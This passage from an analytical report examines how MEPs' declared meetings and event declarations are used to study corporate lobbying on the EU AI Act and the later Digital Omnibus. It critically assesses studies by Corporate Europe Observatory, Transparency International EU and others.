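A second case concerns SME Connect, a network that brings politicians together with small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). Large technology companies belong to its "Friends of SMEs" circle. Three MEPs, Christel Schaldemose, René Repasi and Tang, complained to Parliament's President that SME Connect, a lobby group called Allied for Startups and other organisations with Big Tech funding had used "covert misleading ways" to influence policymakers. The complaint concerned the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, not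 the AI Act. Schyns had found no public follow-up by February 2023.

Schyns asked Voss about the network's role in the AI Act. Voss replied that SME Connect was a platform for discussion and "not an actor in its own right". He said it took no position and sent MEPs no written input. He also pointed out that its entry in the Transparency Register disclosed the technology companies' involvement.

This is a fair answer to the accusation that the network hides its backers. It answers concerns about access less well, because a company can benefit from a discussion with an MEP even if the organiser has no position of its own. The event rule does not settle the matter, because a dinner discussion in Brussels that costs less than €150 a head requires no declaration if the organiser pays for nothing else.

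An MEP's formal tie to such a network may appear in a different document, the declaration of private interests. Transparency International EU's *Kangaroo Group, SME Europe & SME Connect MEP members* (2025) checks these declarations for MEPs in three such networks. It shows that some MEPs in the Kangaroo Group declared their membership and others did not. The Code requires MEPs to list their seats on the boards and committees of outside organisations, along with other "relevant" outside activities. MEPs may disagree about whether ordinary membership is relevant, so a missing entry is not always a breach.

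### Trips by MEPs who worked on the AI Act

No published study appears to have used event declarations to trace lobbying on the AI Act. Schyns relied on declared meetings, interviews and documents obtained through access requests. The number of AI-related trips that companies or think tanks paid for during the negotiations is therefore unknown.

Tang's trip is unlikely to have influenced the AI Act. Tang was not one of the Act's rapporteurs, and the trip began five days after Parliament approved the final text.

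Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who negotiated the AI Act as a shadow rapporteur, filed the most overdue declaration in Kergueno's study, 1,254 days late. Kergueno does not name the event or the payer, but the event could not have involved lobbying on the Commission's proposal. Hahn submitted the form between December 2022 and February 2023, so the event must have ended by early September 2019, more than a year and a half before the Commission published the proposal.

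A proper check would start with the forms that Benifei, Dragoș Tudorache, Voss, Hahn and the other shadow rapporteurs filed for events between April 2021 and March 2024, and look up each event separately. It should also include forms they signed after that period, since Hahn's took more than three years to appear.

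## What studies of AI Act lobbying found in the meeting records

Corporate Europe Observatory has twice counted MEPs' declared meetings on AI, in February and November 2023. Both counts appeared in reports campaigning against Big Tech while the AI Act was still under negotiation. The group published the underlying data, so anyone can repeat the counts. Its claims that the meetings changed the law need different evidence.

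### The count to January 2023

For the first study, Schyns used Parltrack's copy of the meetings register from 16 January 2023, which contained 35,287 meetings. Schyns counted a meeting as about AI if its title or "related" field mentioned artificial intelligence or a similar phrase in any language, or AIDA, a temporary Parliament committee on AI. This gave 1,012 meetings with 551 lobbyists. Schyns sorted the lobbyists by type using public information.

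| Type of organisation | Meetings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 391 | 39% |
| Trade associations | 174 | 17% |
| Public authorities | 154 | 15% |
| Civil society | 130 | 13% |
| Universities, think tanks and research institutes | 127 | 13% |
| Unclassified | 36 | 4% |

Companies and trade associations had 565 of the meetings, or 56%. Google had the most of any organisation, with 28, followed by the European consumer organisation BEUC with 18 and Microsoft with 14. Siemens had 12, the digital rights network EDRi 11 and Meta 10.

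Google, Microsoft and Meta together had 52 meetings, 9% of the business total. Some trade associations also represent them, such as DOT Europe, which had nine meetings. Even so, the 56% mostly measures business access in general, while the study's argument is about Big Tech.

The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) and the liberal Renew group reported 61% of the meetings with industry but 23% of those with civil society. The Greens and the Left reported nearly half of the civil society meetings and 13% of the industry ones.

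The data goes back to 2019, almost two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act, so some of the 1,012 meetings must have been about other work on AI. The search also missed relevant meetings with vague subjects.

### How far the 56% could move

Even if all 36 unclassified meetings were with business, its share would rise only to 59%. Leaving out public authorities changes the share more, and there is a case for doing so because EU rules do not treat member states' authorities as lobbyists. Without public authorities and the unclassified meetings, business had 69% of meetings.

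Unreported meetings are a bigger uncertainty. If MEPs failed to report 500 meetings on AI, 70% of them with business, adding these would raise the business share to about 61%. But adding about 300 unreported meetings, only 30% of them with business, would lower the share to half and eliminate the business majority.

The higher figure is more plausible, because the groups that mostly met industry also published fewer meetings. *The Elephant in the Room* (Teixeira, Hinds and Pearson, 2022) gives an average of 27 published meetings per EPP member and 112 per Green member between July 2019 and June 2022. The text calls these annual averages, but they match the study's total only if they cover all three years. If EPP members had published as many meetings as the Greens, the share of published meetings that were with business would probably have been higher.

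Some MEPs who were required to report their meetings did so only after Schyns contacted them. Jean-Lin Lacapelle and Jaak Madison, the shadow rapporteurs for the far-right Identity and Democracy group, still reported none. No one else in their group reported a meeting on AI either, which Schyns found "highly doubtful".

However, the group published few meetings on any subject. By May 2021, only nine of its 74 MEPs had disclosed a meeting, according to Zornoza (2021). Its members averaged 2.5 published meetings over three years, and about 3% of all meetings in Schyns's data concerned AI. At those rates, the whole group would have published only about five AI meetings. The fact that it published none is therefore weak evidence that it hid AI lobbying in particular, though its two shadow rapporteurs had a duty to publish their meetings.

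The old rule did not cover assistants' meetings, so the missing contacts may also have been the more useful ones. One assistant told Schyns that successful lobbyists find it more productive to meet assistants, because assistants and political advisers do the drafting.

### The count for 2023

The second study, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, used Parltrack's 12 October 2023 copy of the meeting records, which contained 51,846 meetings, 12,924 of them from that year. The group identified 277 of the 2023 meetings as about AI. Companies and trade associations had 185 of these (67%), and civil society had about 10%.

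March was the busiest month, with 67 meetings. The American Chamber of Commerce had seven, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each. That month Benifei and Tudorache, the two rapporteurs, proposed treating systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. The timing suggests that lobbyists were reacting to the proposal, but it does not show whether the lobbying changed it.

Comparing the two copies of the register also gives a measure of late reporting. Excluding 2023 meetings, the October copy contained 38,922, which is 3,635 more than the whole January copy. If Parltrack counted the same way both times, MEPs added at least 3,635 pre-2023 meetings in nine months, an increase of about 10%.

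If AI meetings were declared late at the same rate, the first study missed about 100 of them. Business would still have had a majority with those meetings added, with 51% of the total if none of them were its own and 60% if all were.

Late reporting also makes the end of the second count unreliable. MEPs had reported 225 AI meetings held in 2023 before Parliament's vote in June, but only 52 held in the following four months. Lobbying of MEPs may have fallen as the talks moved into trilogues, but MEPs could also have been delaying entries, because the old rule tied the deadline for publishing a meeting to a vote and no vote on the AI Act was due that autumn.

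Corporate Europe Observatory presents the 67% as an increase from 56% in 2019–2022. It appears to have taken the earlier figure from the first study rather than recounting those years from the newer data. The definitions may also differ, because the second study's method does not mention AIDA. AIDA, a parliamentary committee studying AI in general, could well have met more academics and officials than MEPs did while amending a law.

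Nobody has published the number of meetings that the first study included only because they mentioned AIDA. If 30% of these were with business, removing about 300 of them would raise the first study's business share to 67% and eliminate the increase. That seems too many, since it is nearly a third of the meetings the study counted. Some of the increase is therefore probably real, but the eleven-point difference does not reliably measure it.

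In its press release, Corporate Europe Observatory described the 2023 meetings as "on the AI Act", although the study's search covered AI in general. The mismatch probably matters less for 2023 than for earlier years, because the Act was the Parliament's main AI law that year.

The same study found that senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 of them (87%) with industry. This share cannot be combined with the figure for MEPs because the Commission and Parliament had different disclosure rules.

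### Meta and the far right

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would loosen the AI Act and EU data protection law. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) counted 38 meetings between Meta and far-right MEPs since the 2024 election, compared with one in the whole previous term. The 38 were with members of the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations. The study does not list the groups it counted as far-right in the previous term, when two of these three did not exist.

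Since November 2023 all MEPs have had to publish their meetings, so the number was bound to rise even if Meta did nothing new. Other data gives a rough idea of how much. ECR members averaged 6.6 published meetings in the first three years of the last term, according to Teixeira and colleagues, and 55.5 in the 21 months to February 2026, according to EU Matrix. The later monthly rate is about 14 times as high. The Patriots averaged 28.6 over the same 21 months, about 20 times the earlier monthly rate of Identity and Democracy. Both ratios are somewhat too high, because EU Matrix counts each organisation at a meeting separately and leaves out MEPs who declared nothing.

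One meeting in a five-year term is equivalent to 0.3 in the 18 months that the new count covered, and multiplying that by 20 gives six. The far-right groups have also gained seats, which might add a few more meetings, but the total would still be well short of 38. On these figures, the general growth in publication explains perhaps a quarter of Meta's meetings.

The weak point of this calculation is its baseline of a single recorded meeting. Few far-right MEPs published their meetings in the last term, so Meta could have met them many times without leaving a record. The register shows that Meta now has substantial contact with these groups, but not how much contact it had before.

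Comparisons within the current term avoid this problem because the rule has not changed. Meta met four far-right MEPs in the week of 8 December 2025, and most of the entries mentioned the Digital Omnibus. *5 things to know about U.S. lobbying in Brussels* (Dalla Vecchia and Di Sario, 2026) cites Bram Vranken, a researcher at Corporate Europe Observatory, as saying that Meta met the Patriots more than any other group that December and January.

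Dalla Vecchia and Di Sario found that the three groups, which hold 27% of the seats, received 11.8% of the outreach from American organisations as a whole. Meta therefore looks like an exception, and its meetings are poor evidence of a wider alliance between American companies and the far right.

Vranken's explanation, in The Brussels Times' *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules*, is that the far right supports the Commission's deregulation plans. If so, Meta was meeting MEPs who already agreed with it. That might help the company organise a majority, but it would not mean the meetings changed anyone's mind.

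Google and Meta did not answer Schyns's questions in 2023, and Microsoft said it was "unable to accommodate" the request. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU* page of company responses lists no reply from any of the three to the 2026 study. It describes several trade associations and other companies as rejecting Corporate Europe Observatory's claims, but they were responding to a separate report on the proposed Digital Fairness Act. The lack of answers from Google, Meta and Microsoft does not confirm the counts, which others can check in the register, but it leaves the public without their account of what they asked for in the meetings.

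### Amazon and the uses of Integrity Watch

Corporate Europe Observatory relied on Parltrack for its 2023 counts. Transparency International EU, which runs Integrity Watch, does not appear to have published its own count of MEPs' meetings on the AI Act. General studies of disclosure and work by others, including journalists, have used the group's Parliament data.

Kroet's *EU Parliament ban doesn't impact Amazon's meetings with lawmakers* gives a Euronews count of 66 meetings between MEPs and Amazon in the year to June 2025. Most were with EPP members, while the Social Democrats and Renew had nine each. Jörgen Warborn, a Swedish EPP member, met the company most often, five times.

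Kroet does not say how many of the meetings concerned the AI Act. Warborn's meetings were about small businesses and digital infrastructure. Axel Voss met Amazon along with other companies to discuss copyright and AI. Alexandra Geese, a German Green, had listed an event organised by a German region at which broadcasters also spoke. It is reasonable to count the last two as meetings with Amazon, but they did not give the company the same access as a private meeting with an MEP.

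Amazon's 66 meetings in a year, or 5.5 a month, are in line with later data. Dalla Vecchia and Di Sario counted 458 meetings for Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in about 16 months from January 2025, an average of nearly six a month per company.

They also found that leading American technology companies had 20% more meetings a month after Donald Trump returned to office than in the preceding months. The disclosure rule did not change, so it cannot explain the difference. But the earlier period began in July 2024, when the new Parliament had just convened and had few laws to work on.

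Kergueno calculated from Integrity Watch's better-categorised Commission data that only 16% of the meetings logged since December 2024 involved NGOs. That figure covers meetings on every subject, all held after the AI Act had passed, so it is not evidence about who lobbied MEPs on the Act.

### From access to influence

No published study appears to match individual meetings on the AI Act with the amendments MEPs later tabled. Schyns came closest, by comparing what the political groups proposed for general-purpose AI. The Greens and the Left, which met civil society more, wanted to treat it as high-risk. Renew wanted the original developers to meet only the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the EPP proposed a limited assessment.

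Schyns notes that this division mirrors the one in the meetings, and that the right-of-centre amendments resembled the position of the large technology companies. But a party's ideology could explain both its amendments and the people it chooses to meet. The ECR's record is also hard to square with a simple link between meetings and amendments, because its amendment went furthest towards exempting general-purpose AI, yet its members had published very few meetings on any subject.

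The outcome is also unclear evidence of influence. In February 2023 Schyns expected Parliament to postpone the question of general-purpose AI, and called this a win for Big Tech. That June, after the busiest months of lobbying in the second study, Parliament voted for new duties on the developers of foundation models, the large models on which other systems are built. It did not classify all general-purpose AI as high-risk, and Corporate Europe Observatory presents this as a success for the lobbyists. Both descriptions of the vote are accurate, but the claim of influence is hard to test if postponement and new duties can each count as a corporate victory.

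Occasionally an MEP describes what was said in a meeting, which the register does not show. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, told Corporate Europe Observatory that OpenAI had demonstrated ChatGPT and asked for "flexibility", and that Microsoft's ethics staff had argued for voluntary commitments. Her account is useful evidence of what the companies wanted, though her group continued to favour strict rules.

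The 2026 study by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compares lobby groups' requests with the Commission's proposals. For example, the trade association DigitalEurope asked the EU to abolish registration of AI systems, and the Commission proposed to end the duty to register systems that their developers had judged not to be high-risk. Other matches are looser. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse requests for personal data that took disproportionate effort, whereas the Commission's text dealt with people who abuse their right to make such requests.

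These comparisons concern the Commission's proposal. Meta's meetings with MEPs in December 2025 came too late to shape it, but they could have affected Parliament's response. Parliament approved the changes to the AI Act in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Matheson's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act*. Linking that result to lobbying would require evidence of how the MEPs who met Meta voted, and whether they already held the same view before the meetings.

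In *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023) used software to look for links between lobby groups and MEPs, comparing the groups' position papers with MEPs' speeches and amendments from 2014 to 2019. They checked the resulting pairs partly against Integrity Watch's meeting data, which supplied 1,365 links between 125 MEPs and 565 lobby groups.

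The best version of the software scored 0.77 in these checks, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suresh and colleagues stress that a match shows similar views but does not prove influence. Their data also predates the AI Act and leaves out individual companies such as Google and Microsoft.

Transparency International EU used a narrower design in October 2026 to study a different law, which reduced companies' sustainability duties. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026) examined corporate lobbying positions alongside the meetings of Valdis Dombrovskis, the Commissioner in charge, and Parliament's rapporteur, Jörgen Warborn, the MEP who had met Amazon five times. Fewer than one in ten of the meetings held by Warborn and by Dombrovskis and his cabinet were with NGOs. Kergueno and colleagues concluded that the final law closely reflected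 the demands of a narrow set of industry voices.

This design has clear advantages over counting every meeting on a subject, because it covers people with real power over the text, all of whom had to publish their meetings throughout the period. Kergueno and colleagues also give the date they retrieved the data and warn that MEPs can publish meetings later. They also quote ExxonMobil's claim that one of the laws had been "modified because of our advocacy". However, a company may exaggerate its achievements, and a law can resemble a lobbyist's demands because lawmakers wanted the same thing from the start.

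The same approach would suit the AI Act, since its rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs had to publish their lobby meetings from the beginning. A researcher could list each company's demands, note which MEPs it met before the June 2022 amendment deadline, and compare those MEPs' amendments with the Commission's proposal and the final law. The list would have to include the demands that failed, because a study of only the successful ones would make any lobbyist seem powerful.
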